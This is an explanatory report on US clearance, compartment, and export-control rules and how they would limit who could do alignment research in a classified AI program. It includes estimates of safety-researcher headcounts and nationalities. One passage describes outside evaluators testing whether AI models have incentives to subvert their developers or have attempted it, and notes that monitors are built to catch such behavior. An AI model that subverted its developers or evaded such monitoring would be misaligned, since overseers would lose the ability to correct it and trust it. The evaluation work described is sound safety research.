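# Security clearances and who could do alignment research in a classified AI program

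## What a clearance is, and which AI safety jobs would need one

A security clearance is a decision by the US government that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Soldiers, diplomats, weapons designers and defense contractor staff hold clearances. Few people who work on AI safety have needed one, because private companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and guard them as commercial property.

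Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and of detecting when they don't. If the government moved frontier AI development into a classified program, an idea that has had prominent backers since 2024, the people who do this work would need official permission to see the models they study. Many of them are not US citizens, and with narrow exceptions only citizens can hold a clearance. Whether a classified program could staff its safety work therefore depends on how many of the safety jobs would involve secrets, whom the rules exclude, who among the rest would fail vetting or turn the job down, and how long the government takes to decide.

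### How the government keeps and shares secrets

President Obama's Executive Order 13526, from 2009, sorts secrets into three levels by the harm a leak could do. Officials may mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. They may classify only information that the government owns, controls, or has produced or commissioned, and only if its subject is on a fixed list, which includes weapons, intelligence activities, and scientific or technological matters that relate to national security. They may not classify basic research with no clear relation to national security.

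So a model that a company trains with its own money and keeps on its own servers normally falls outside the order, however dangerous the model is, until the government gains control of it, for instance by contract. (Nuclear weapons data and inventions under patent secrecy orders follow separate statutes.)

A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified material, but whoever is in charge of a particular document grants access only when the person's job requires it. Security officers call this requirement "need to know". Someone with a Top Secret clearance who works on satellites has no right to read Top Secret files about submarines. Frontier developers have worked on nearly the opposite principle. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites unnamed sources who said that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could also see the technical details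 of many of its projects. A safety researcher who moved from such a company into a classified program would probably notice the loss of that freedom, even with a clearance.

Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence material that requires approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. Officials divide it into compartments and approve people for each one separately. A special access program similarly restricts access to a weapon or operation that a department head judges too sensitive for the ordinary rules. Its managers keep a list of the people they have admitted, and a clearance alone isn't enough to get on it. A classified AI program could use either system. For example, it might put the weights of its best model in one compartment and the record of how it trained that model in another.

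People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a company whose government contract involves secrets, has to sponsor them for a particular job. The company must first hold a facility clearance, which is the government's approval of its ownership, management and security arrangements. The need for a sponsor restricts alignment research more than most defense work, because much of it is done in universities, small nonprofits and grant-funded projects that have no such contract. Even an independent researcher with a spotless record cannot get a clearance until a sponsor has a classified job to fill.

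Once an applicant has a sponsor, they fill in a long questionnaire and investigators check the answers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a professor who held executive posts at the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) says investigators may look into employment, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use. They may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives, and the CIA adds a polygraph test. In the last stage, adjudication, officials weigh the findings against published guidelines and grant or refuse the clearance. The process commonly takes months.

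When waiting months is too long, the government can grant an interim clearance, which is temporary eligibility based on partial checks while the full investigation continues. In January 2025, President Trump authorized interim access to Top Secret and SCI material for up to six months so that new White House staff could start work. As a cautionary example, the professor cites an aide who may have had such access and who worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process. An administration in a hurry to staff an AI program could also use interim clearances, with the same risk that people work for long periods without full vetting.

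### Who has proposed a classified AI program

A classified AI program would be a government-run or government-controlled effort in which frontier models and the research on them are state secrets. The best-known case for one is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would matter too much to military power for the government to leave it to start-ups, and that company security could not stop Chinese espionage. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, which the companies would join through contracts or a joint venture, and he expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Much of this was a forecast, but he plainly thought a well-run project would be better than the alternatives.

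In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. The specific steps it listed were multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a top defense priority rating for the supplies they need. Secrecy was implied mainly by the comparison to the Manhattan Project. Such a program could spend enormous sums and still leave most of its researchers without clearances, or it could require clearances for all of them.

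Critics of the nuclear comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such analogies are steering AI policy off course. Separately, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, because he wants the technology out of the hands of what he calls oligarchs. Public ownership doesn't require secrecy, and he doesn't argue for a classified program.

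### How far the government had gone by December 2026

President Trump's November 2025 executive order creating the Genesis Mission called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* reproduces the passage. The order set the Department of Energy, its national laboratories, universities and AI companies to work on a shared computing platform for science, but the companies still make the frontier models themselves. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, puts the developers' pledge to the mission at $2.4 billion in computing power.

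Classification itself came in with Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark for the cyberattack abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model.

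The benchmark is secret, and so is much of the scheme around it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but declined to disclose its contents or who had seen it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the agency able to catch its errors. She proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. This would add assessors, but only from institutions already inside the defense system.

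Three days after that order, the president told the national security agencies to adopt commercial AI faster, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Several provisions bear on clearances. Agencies are to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect frontier technology, which may include vetting the companies' personnel. They are also to plan high-security computing facilities and set up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. They must prioritize research on making AI reliable, steerable and controllable, which overlaps with alignment research, and write testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". Some of the government's safety work will therefore be secret. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

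AI companies' models already run on classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) refers to agreements made in May 2026 with eight companies to deploy their models there. An analyst who uses one of these models needs a clearance because of the data on the network, but the engineers who trained the model did not need one to do so. The government is a customer in this arrangement. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, start from that fact in their assessment of the memorandum, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. According to Nguyen, the security agencies depend on models that private laboratories built and the government could not replicate.

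The autumn brought new oversight arrangements but no government takeover. On September 29 six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On October 15 it adopted a charter that gives it until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on risks and discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its November 12 meeting covered the reporting of safety incidents and cyberattacks (CNA, *Trump's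 AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). Although an intelligence chief leads it, its work so far has concerned policy and risks rather than secrecy.

Leaving aside the June 2026 order against the models of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, no published measure makes a developer's own research a state secret. The unpublished annex and framework could go further. But on November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that let four outside organizations examine its unreleased models and publish their findings, subject to redactions of confidential information. OpenAI would be unlikely to arrange this for a classified project.

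The government also has few safety staff of its own. Its civilian testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A classified program would have to recruit most of its safety researchers from AI companies and the nonprofits around them.

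### Which safety jobs touch the secrets

Those researchers vary widely in what they need to see. The most sensitive part of a model is its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it, or remove its safeguards. For other work, researchers only need to send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a paying customer does.

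Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out how they produce its behavior, so they need the weights, or at least tools that read the model's internal states. Researchers who do alignment training change the weights through further training so that the model behaves as intended. Evaluators test what an unreleased model can do and whether it misbehaves. People who work on oversight build the monitors and review procedures that catch bad behavior while a model is in use. Theorists work on mathematical and conceptual questions, such as what it would take to prove that a training method cannot reward deception. Other researchers experiment on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

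OpenAI's November agreements show in unusual detail what access serious outside evaluation requires. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will assess whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether hard testing brings out subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Querying the models could partly answer the second question, but the others require records. Apollo will therefore get training checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), training data, monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged, and conversations with staff. Goodfire, another of the four outside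 groups, will analyze model internals. The blogger still thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The table shows the least access to the program's own model that each kind of work needs, and whether a job with that access would require a clearance under a narrow and a wide secrecy rule. The entries are based on what the work involves, and nobody has measured them.

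| Kind of work | Access to the program's model | Clearance if only the weights are secret | Clearance if the model's outputs and abilities are secret too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment training | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation of unreleased models | Queries; checkpoints and training data for claims about training | Only for work on checkpoints | Yes |
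| Oversight | Queries, plus logs of the model's actions | Mostly no | Yes |
| Theory | Neither | No | No |
| Experiments on open-weight models | Neither (the weights are public) | No | No |

A program might let outside researchers submit training examples through an interface and have its own computers change the weights. Part of alignment training would then not require a clearance. Developers already sell customers a limited service of this kind.

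People need a clearance only for what officials have classified, so the number of cleared jobs depends on what the program decides at the start to put in its classification guide, the document that lists which facts are secret and at what level. In a hypothetical safety staff of 100, 25 people work on interpretability, 20 on alignment training, 25 on evaluation by query, 15 on oversight, 5 on theory and 10 on open-weight models. If only the program's model weights are secret, the 45 people in interpretability and alignment training need clearances. If the model's outputs and abilities are secret too, the 40 people in evaluation and oversight also need them, for a total of 85. If the guide also covers the program's safety methods and results, the remaining 15 need clearances to learn what their colleagues have found.

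One argument for classifying broadly is that test results reveal what a model can do. The government already classifies its measurements of models' cyberattack skill. Under the June order, an engineer at a developer can build and test a model without a clearance, but needs one to see the classified test. Officials would probably apply the same reasoning to a frontier model's other abilities. But each added category of secrets excludes outside evaluators who might catch a mistake. Liu objects to the NSA's benchmark for the same reason.

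Almost any classification guide would leave theory and experiments on open-weight models unclassified, but that would only partly make up for losing access to classified work. The leading American laboratories do not release the weights of even their older models, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes, and developers who want open weights increasingly start with the Chinese families Qwen and DeepSeek. Researchers without clearances would therefore work mostly on models built outside the classified program, and someone with a clearance would still have to check whether their results held for the classified model.

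## Which secrecy rule applies, and what it says about citizenship

The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department each have their own rules for access to secrets, so the citizenship requirement in a classified AI program would depend partly on which of them ran it. All three normally admit only US citizens. If the models stayed in private hands, export law could still limit which employees may work on them, but it treats green-card holders much like citizens. One program could also fall under several systems, for example if it kept its model weights as intelligence secrets while some of its staff handled unclassified weapons data.

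### Ordinary classification

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) sets the basic rule. Officials may grant eligibility for Confidential, Secret or Top Secret material only to US citizens whose backgrounds investigators have checked, and they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The exceptions are temporary eligibility while an investigation continues and limited access for non-citizens with special expertise. The order covers contractors, consultants and grant recipients as well as government staff, so members of a university group doing classified work under a federal grant would face the same citizenship test as agency staff.

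Only present citizenship counts. The order forbids discrimination by national origin, so a researcher from China who has become a US citizen is formally as eligible as one born in the US, although officials may look more closely at relatives and property abroad. Americans with a second citizenship are also eligible. ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) reported that from June 8 of that year, clearance holders across the government could keep foreign passports and use them within limits, under a policy that had previously applied only to SCI decisions.

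Companies with classified contracts follow the industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117. They must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require access to classified information. Before they request a clearance for someone who claims US citizenship, they must see an original or certified document such as a birth certificate, passport or naturalization certificate. Only citizens can receive interim clearances, so a program could put a newly hired American to work after partial checks, but not a Canadian or a Briton.

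### Sensitive compartmented information

The NSA already runs the classified AI benchmark, so a program might well treat its best material as intelligence and place it in SCI compartments. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008, amended 2018) makes US citizenship the first of its threshold criteria for SCI access. The others concern the person's character and loyalty, and whether a foreign power or criminals could put pressure on their family.

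The head of an intelligence agency may make an exception to the criteria on character and family after judging the risk acceptable. Only the director of national intelligence, or someone the director designates, may make an exception on citizenship, and the request requires a letter of compelling need based on specific national security considerations. The present director, Jay Clayton, already has the power to admit foreign alignment researchers to a compartmented program one at a time.

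The family criterion also matters for naturalized researchers. Someone with close relatives who are not US citizens can still get SCI access, but possibly only as a recorded exception. Intelligence agencies have to accept each other's access decisions only when no exception is attached, so another agency might not accept this person's approval.

### Restricted Data and the Energy Department

Congress created a separate category for nuclear secrets, called Restricted Data, which covers the design of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Other information becomes secret only if the government owns or controls it and an official classifies it. Lawyers dispute how far the government could enforce the nuclear rule against a private inventor, but the rule may still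 appeal to anyone who wants to bring privately trained AI models under secrecy. Restricted Data doesn't include AI models as such, so Congress would have to pass a similar law for them.

Such a law wouldn't need a citizenship test, because Section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs access to nuclear secrets, has none. It requires an investigation of a person's character, associations and loyalty, and a finding that their access will not endanger the common defense. It also allows exceptions that are clearly consistent with the national interest. The citizenship test comes from the executive branch. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) reserves clearances for US citizens aged 18 or over, and the citizenship rule in Executive Order 12968 also applies because the order counts atomic secrets as classified information. A president and an energy secretary could change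 both rules without Congress.

The Department of Energy grants Q access, which covers all Restricted Data and other classified information up to Top Secret, and L access, which covers only Restricted Data marked Confidential and other classified information up to Secret. If an AI program copied this arrangement and marked its weights Secret, interpretability researchers would need the equivalent of Q access. The department also grants Secret and Top Secret clearances for non-nuclear work. It would probably use those if it built a classified AI program on the Genesis Mission without a new law, and the citizenship requirement would be the same.

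### What a non-citizen can get instead

A limited access authorization, or LAA, lets a non-citizen with rare skills see specified classified material without holding a clearance. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, an LAA allows access no higher than Secret, covers one program or project, and ends with that project.

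Under the industrial security rule, a non-citizen qualifies for access only with "unique or unusual skills or expertise" that a specific government contract urgently needs, and only when no US citizen who is cleared, or could be, is readily available. The contractor makes the request, a senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must approve it, and the agency that oversees the contractor's security (the Defense Department for most contractors) makes the decision. At the Energy Department, the senior official responsible for the program must approve the request, and the contractor must describe in detail its efforts to find a US citizen. The department also requires a background investigation as deep as the one for a Top Secret clearance, even though the access granted goes no higher than Secret.

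An LAA under the industrial rule, whoever approves it, does not give access to Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence information, communications security material such as codes, or secrets that another government supplied. However, a citizen of a NATO country may see NATO secrets for a specific NATO contract if their own government certifies their clearance.

Executive Order 12968 adds two conditions. Investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life, and the person may see only material that the US government would release to their country of citizenship. The second condition would probably matter more for AI. Even if officials trusted a particular British researcher, they would also have to consider whether the United States would show the same material to the United Kingdom. If the US government had decided not to share a model's weights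 with any other country, no foreigner could get an LAA for those weights, including citizens of the closest allies. An agency head may waive both conditions to further substantial national security interests, but the industrial rule's list of excluded material would still apply to a contractor.

If officials mark the weights Top Secret at the start, they rule out LAAs for interpretability and alignment training. If they mark them Secret and agree to share them with a few allies, people from those countries may be able to get LAAs, but the rule reserves these for "rare circumstances".

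### Export control

Export controls restrict the transfer of listed goods, software and know-how to foreign countries and people. They don't make the material classified, and a private company can hold it without a clearance. The Commerce Department controls commercial technology with possible military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls weapons and the technical data behind them through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

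Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this a deemed export. When an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a colleague on a visa from India, the company needs a license if sending the same information to India would require one.

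The definition covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs directly. Model weights are not clearly source code or object code. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list as technology, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

A model can raise export problems even when its weights are not on the list. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that some of a frontier model's answers can be controlled technology. Staff may draw out such answers when they test whether an unreleased model can help make chemical or nuclear weapons, and the company has then released controlled technology to them. The article recommends that developers adopt technology control plans, which are written rules on which staff may reach controlled technology and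 under what screening and logging. Defense contractors and chip makers have used these plans for decades. The plans ordinarily record who opened which stored files, but a model generates its answers on demand, so the article advises developers to log staff prompts and the model's answers.

Export law defines a foreign person more narrowly than a security officer would. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that the deemed export rule does not apply to naturalized citizens, green-card holders, or people with protected status, such as refugees and those granted asylum. It does apply to students, tourists, and employees on work visas. ITAR makes the same distinction.

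The EAR and ITAR differ on which of a foreign person's countries count. The EAR counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian who becomes a British citizen and is treated as British, even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. Under ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The Commerce Department would therefore treat a researcher who left China as a teenager and became Canadian as only Canadian, while the State Department would treat the same researcher as both Canadian and Chinese.

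A job offer to a Chinese national can fall through if the work is covered by ITAR, because the State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals. The Commerce Department will consider applications for EAR licenses, but it offers Chinese nationals no exception like those that let nationals of partner countries receive some technology without a license. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until the department decides. A developer often can't tell in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or ITAR, so Just Security expects companies to exclude some Chinese nationals from certain weapons evaluations but let them use the model for other work.

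Sending the technology to a researcher in London or Toronto is an ordinary export, and the license requirement depends on the destination. Under BIS's *Activities that are not deemed reexports*, an overseas company that may lawfully hold the technology can share it with an employee from a third country if, among other conditions, the EAR would allow an export to that country. Section 126.18 of ITAR has a comparable provision, which relies on a security clearance from the host government or on the employer's screening for substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties there.

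### Who is admitted under each system

The table shows the usual rule for each group. A "dual citizen" is an American who also holds another citizenship. The last column covers people who work outside the United States and are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. "Released" means the US government has decided that the person's country may have the material.

| System | US citizen | Dual citizen | Green-card holder | Visa holder, allied country | Visa holder, China | Researcher abroad |
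|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification (EO 12968, 32 CFR 117.10) | Eligible | Eligible | No clearance; LAA up to Secret if released to their country | No clearance; LAA up to Secret if released to their country | No clearance; LAA only if released to China | No clearance; normally only through their own government |
| SCI (ICD 704) | Eligible | Eligible | Only if the intelligence director makes an exception | Same exception | Same exception | Same exception |
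| Restricted Data (Q or L access) | Eligible | Eligible | No; an LAA does not reach it | No; an LAA does not reach it | No; an LAA does not reach it | Only through an agreement between governments |
| EAR (deemed exports) | No license | No license | No license | License only if the technology needs one for their country; some exceptions | License if the technology needs one for China; no comparable exception | Ordinary export; depends on destination |
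| ITAR | No license | No license | No license | License, usually | Policy of denial | License, or screening at an authorized foreign employer |

Under both sets of export regulations, a green-card holder with Chinese citizenship who has lived in California for fifteen years can work on the weights just as a US citizen can. Under ordinary classification, they cannot hold a clearance, and they could get an LAA only if the United States were willing to release the weights to China, which it would not be. A British colleague who arrived last year on a work visa may need an export license, but she has at least a theoretical chance of an LAA.

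A developer that had built its safety team around export law would therefore lose its green-card holders if the government classified its weights. Someone who wanted to protect the model and keep the team could argue for export control with a strict technology control plan instead of classification. The main objection is that export control protects less well against spies. It regulates what foreign persons receive and leaves the vetting of American employees to the company, while a clearance requires a government investigation of every staff member.

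### The United Kingdom's approach

British rules treat nationality and residence separately. Nationality mainly affects who may hold a civil service post. UK, Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK can hold most posts, as can some Europeans, but departments reserve certain sensitive posts for UK nationals.

British vetting officers need records they can examine, so they normally want three years' residence in the United Kingdom for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for Security Check clearance, which gives regular access to Secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to Top Secret. The American ten-year condition for LAAs has the same purpose, but in the United States long residence never substitutes for citizenship. An Australian who has lived in London for six years can apply for a post that needs Security Check clearance, but after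 six years in Washington she could not hold an American Secret clearance, even with a green card.

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, has used this flexibility. In its 2025 job advertisements, it required every recruit to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a basic check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. It strongly preferred people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, and said some posts would need further vetting. It also encouraged people who did not meet the standard civil service nationality rules to apply, because it might be able to hire applicants of any nationality.

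This shows that a government can run serious AI safety testing with foreign staff, but it isn't a close match for a classified American program because the Institute tests models that private companies own. If Britain built a frontier model as a state secret, it might reserve the jobs with the most direct access to the model's weights for its own nationals. Many of the other jobs could still go to long-term residents.

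### One researcher under every rule

Suppose a Canadian citizen on a work visa does interpretability research for an AI developer in San Francisco. Her work requires access to the weights of the company's best model, and for now her employer decides whether she gets it.

If the Commerce Department put the weights on its control list, a Canadian researcher could probably continue her work, because the company would follow the rules for Canada, which require no license for most listed technology. But the department can also write a control that covers all foreigners, as it briefly did for two Anthropic models in June 2026, and then her citizenship would not help her.

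ITAR would affect her if her work elicited weapons data from the model. Her employer would need a State Department license that covered her, and could expect to get one. But if she had once held Chinese citizenship, the policy of denial would apply, whatever her current citizenship. Her employer would probably keep her out of weapons evaluations and let her continue the rest of her work.

Classifying the weights as Secret would stop her work at once, since she could get neither a clearance nor interim access. The company could request an LAA, but it would have to show that her skills were unusual and urgently needed for the contract, which is plausible in a field as small as interpretability. It would also have to show that no suitable American was available, which is harder if an American colleague works beside her. The government would have to be willing to release the weights to Canada.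 Investigators would need to cover the last ten years of her life, and Canadian authorities could probably help with the six she spent in Toronto. If the LAA were granted, she would see only the material for that project and would lose access when it ended.

A Canadian researcher in a US program could not get a limited access authorization (LAA) at Top Secret. To work in a sensitive compartmented information (SCI) compartment, she would need the director of national intelligence, or his designee, to accept a letter of compelling need. Under a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act and the present Energy Department rules, she would have no individual route to access. A separate agreement might let the United States share the information with Canada, but it would cover people working on the Canadian side.

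A green card would free her from both sets of export regulations but would not change her position under any of the classification rules. Citizenship would make her eligible under all of them, and she could keep her Canadian passport. Permanent residents can normally apply for citizenship after five years, or three if they are married to a US citizen. Her employer could not request a clearance, and the investigation could not start, until she had naturalized.

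She could also move to London. As a Commonwealth citizen, she could take most civil service jobs once she had the right to work, and the AI Security Institute could hire her after the baseline check. A Counter-Terrorist Check would normally require her to have lived in the UK for three years, and Security Check clearance for five, but neither would require her to become a British citizen.

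## Counting alignment researchers by citizenship and country

A classified program could normally clear only alignment researchers who are US citizens, and nobody appears to have published how many are. There are estimates of how many people work in the field and who employs them, and better figures on the birthplaces, degrees and visas of AI researchers in general. With some assumptions, these give a wide range for the share of alignment researchers who are citizens.

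### How many people do this work

The most detailed count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post by Stephen McAleese on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. He listed the organizations he knew of and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs). His total was 604 FTEs in technical AI safety, at 67 active organizations, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100, respectively.

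For each organization, he made what he calls "an intuitive guess" based on its staff page, LinkedIn and its research. He counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, which he concedes could miss many people at the large developers who work on safety only some of the time.

Several readers thought the total was too low. One noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up when he revised them, and suggested that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100 percent, which would make the true figure 900 to 1,200. That argument is weaker than it seems, because part of the increase came from a change in method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organization started with one person and grew steadily. In 2025 he gave each organization its present size for every year since its founding, which raises the early years whether or not his current count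 is too low. But he also added organizations he had left out before, and there may be more of those.

The count of 604 is also too broad. It includes 20 FTEs at MATS, which mainly trains researchers; 18 at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley; and a few at companies that sell protection against attacks on AI systems. Many of these people do useful work, but they are not an obvious source of staff for a classified interpretability team.

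Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21 percent a year to his data, and if the field kept growing at that rate, it had about 770 technical FTEs by December 2026.

### Where they work

McAleese did not record countries, so the table sorts his 604 FTEs by the country of each organization's main office. A Briton at Anthropic in San Francisco counts under the United States, and an American at Google DeepMind in London counts under the United Kingdom. Groups that work mostly remotely or have no clear main office are in a separate row.

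| Country of main office | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Share | Organizations (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 362 | 60% | Anthropic (40), METR (31), Goodfire (29), MATS (20), Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), Constellation (18), OpenAI (15), FAR (15), Transluce (15), Northeastern's Bau group (12), others (147) |
| United Kingdom | 143 | 24% | AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30), Apollo Research (19), Krueger group at Cambridge (15), Conjecture (10), London Initiative for AI Safety (10), others (9) |
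| Canada | 10 | 2% | LawZero (10) |
| China | 10 | 2% | Yang group at Peking University (10) |
| Czech Republic | 10 | 2% | GoodAI (5), ACS (5) |
| Switzerland | 3 | Under 1% | Lakera (3) |
| Remote or unclear | 66 | 11% | Apart Research (30), Timaeus (8), others (28) |

About four in ten of the FTEs are therefore at organizations that are outside the United States or have no clear home country. Some of the people there are Americans, to whom the government could give clearances, but most probably are not.

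Google DeepMind is the hardest organization to assign to a country. It belongs to an American company, has its headquarters in London, and employs safety researchers in both London and California. If half of its 30 FTEs were in California, the American total would rise to 377. A US government that took control of Google's frontier models would have to decide early on what to do about the researchers in London.

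The AI Security Institute, which can hire people of any nationality, was the largest employer on the list. McAleese listed 50 technical FTEs there and another 25 in governance. He listed 10 FTEs at its American counterpart, the government's civilian testing center, all of them non-technical.

Of the American FTEs, 60 were at companies that build frontier models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta), 106 were in university groups, and 196 were at independent nonprofits and small companies such as METR, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. The developers' numbers are the least reliable part of the count, but if these proportions are right, five out of six safety researchers in the United States would need a new employer or a new contract before anyone could sponsor them for a clearance.

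### Safety teams at the frontier developers

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) compared the number of safety staff at leading laboratories with their total workforce in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to an unsigned summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 at DeepMind and Anthropic together.

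McAleese had counted 85 people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, less than a quarter of Olson's total for four companies. He counted 15 at OpenAI, compared with her 200. The summary is second-hand and does not give Olson's definition of a safety job. Her figure could include people who moderate abuse of the products, write policy or try to break the models before release, most of whom McAleese would have left out.

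Growth explains some of the gap, but not much. Fortune (2026) reported that research and engineering headcount at OpenAI has grown by about 97 percent a year, compared with 23 percent a year for hiring across the sector since 2022. At OpenAI's rate, any headcount is out of date within months. But a team of 15 that doubled in a year would have 30 people, and Olson's column appeared only about six months after McAleese's post.

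Safety teams have also become harder to distinguish from the rest of the company. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees were moved to other teams. The Next Web dates this to February 2026 and reports that OpenAI later merged its safety work into its research division as its head of safety left. Transferred employees may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer count them from staff pages.

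Safety work has also spread beyond the main safety team at Google. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the work of DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group working on existential risk from AI, but does not give its size. (One of McAleese's readers had put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, not 30.) Two years earlier, that team did much of the company's work on its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules for handling severe risks from new models. According to the summary, a great many teams at Google now share this work. The summary also describes researchers who now work closely with the staff who build Gemini, Google's main model, so that their results go into the product. An engineer who installs a misuse detector in Gemini is doing safety work during that job, but a count of safety researchers might or might not include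 her.

The only company-made list of Anthropic's alignment researchers is partial. In 2025 Anthropic named the ten members of its new Safeguards Research Team, which works on jailbreaks, automated testing and monitoring. McAleese's estimate of 40 for the entire company is probably too low, since this one team would be a quarter of that total and Anthropic also had interpretability and alignment teams.

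The broader definition may be more useful for a classified program, because someone who tries to break an unreleased model needs access to it whether or not she is called an alignment researcher. Replacing McAleese's 15 at OpenAI with Olson's 200 would raise the American total from 362 to about 550. Applying McAleese's 21 percent growth rate to the original 362 gives about 460 by December 2026. A reasonable range for safety researchers in the United States is therefore 360 to 550, with 460 as a middle figure. These figures rest on McAleese's estimates from staff pages and a columnist's tally, and a careful census could produce a number outside this range.

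### What training programs record about nationality

The most direct evidence on nationality comes from MATS, the largest program that prepares people for alignment research. It pairs fellows with established researchers for 12 weeks, and about three-quarters of the fellows stay for another six to twelve months. The announcement *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* states that all nationalities may apply and that "roughly 50% of fellows are international".

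MATS is large enough for this to matter to the whole field. According to the same announcement, it has had 446 fellows over four years, and about 80 percent of alumni, or roughly 360 people, work directly in AI safety or security. McAleese's total for technical and non-technical work combined was 1,100, so something like a third of the field may have come through MATS.

The announcement doesn't define "international". It could mean people who are not US citizens, or people who live outside the United States. An Indian citizen with a green card who grew up in New Jersey might count under the first definition but not the second. Fellows also work in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on their mentor, so the 50 percent figure covers a group that is partly outside the United States.

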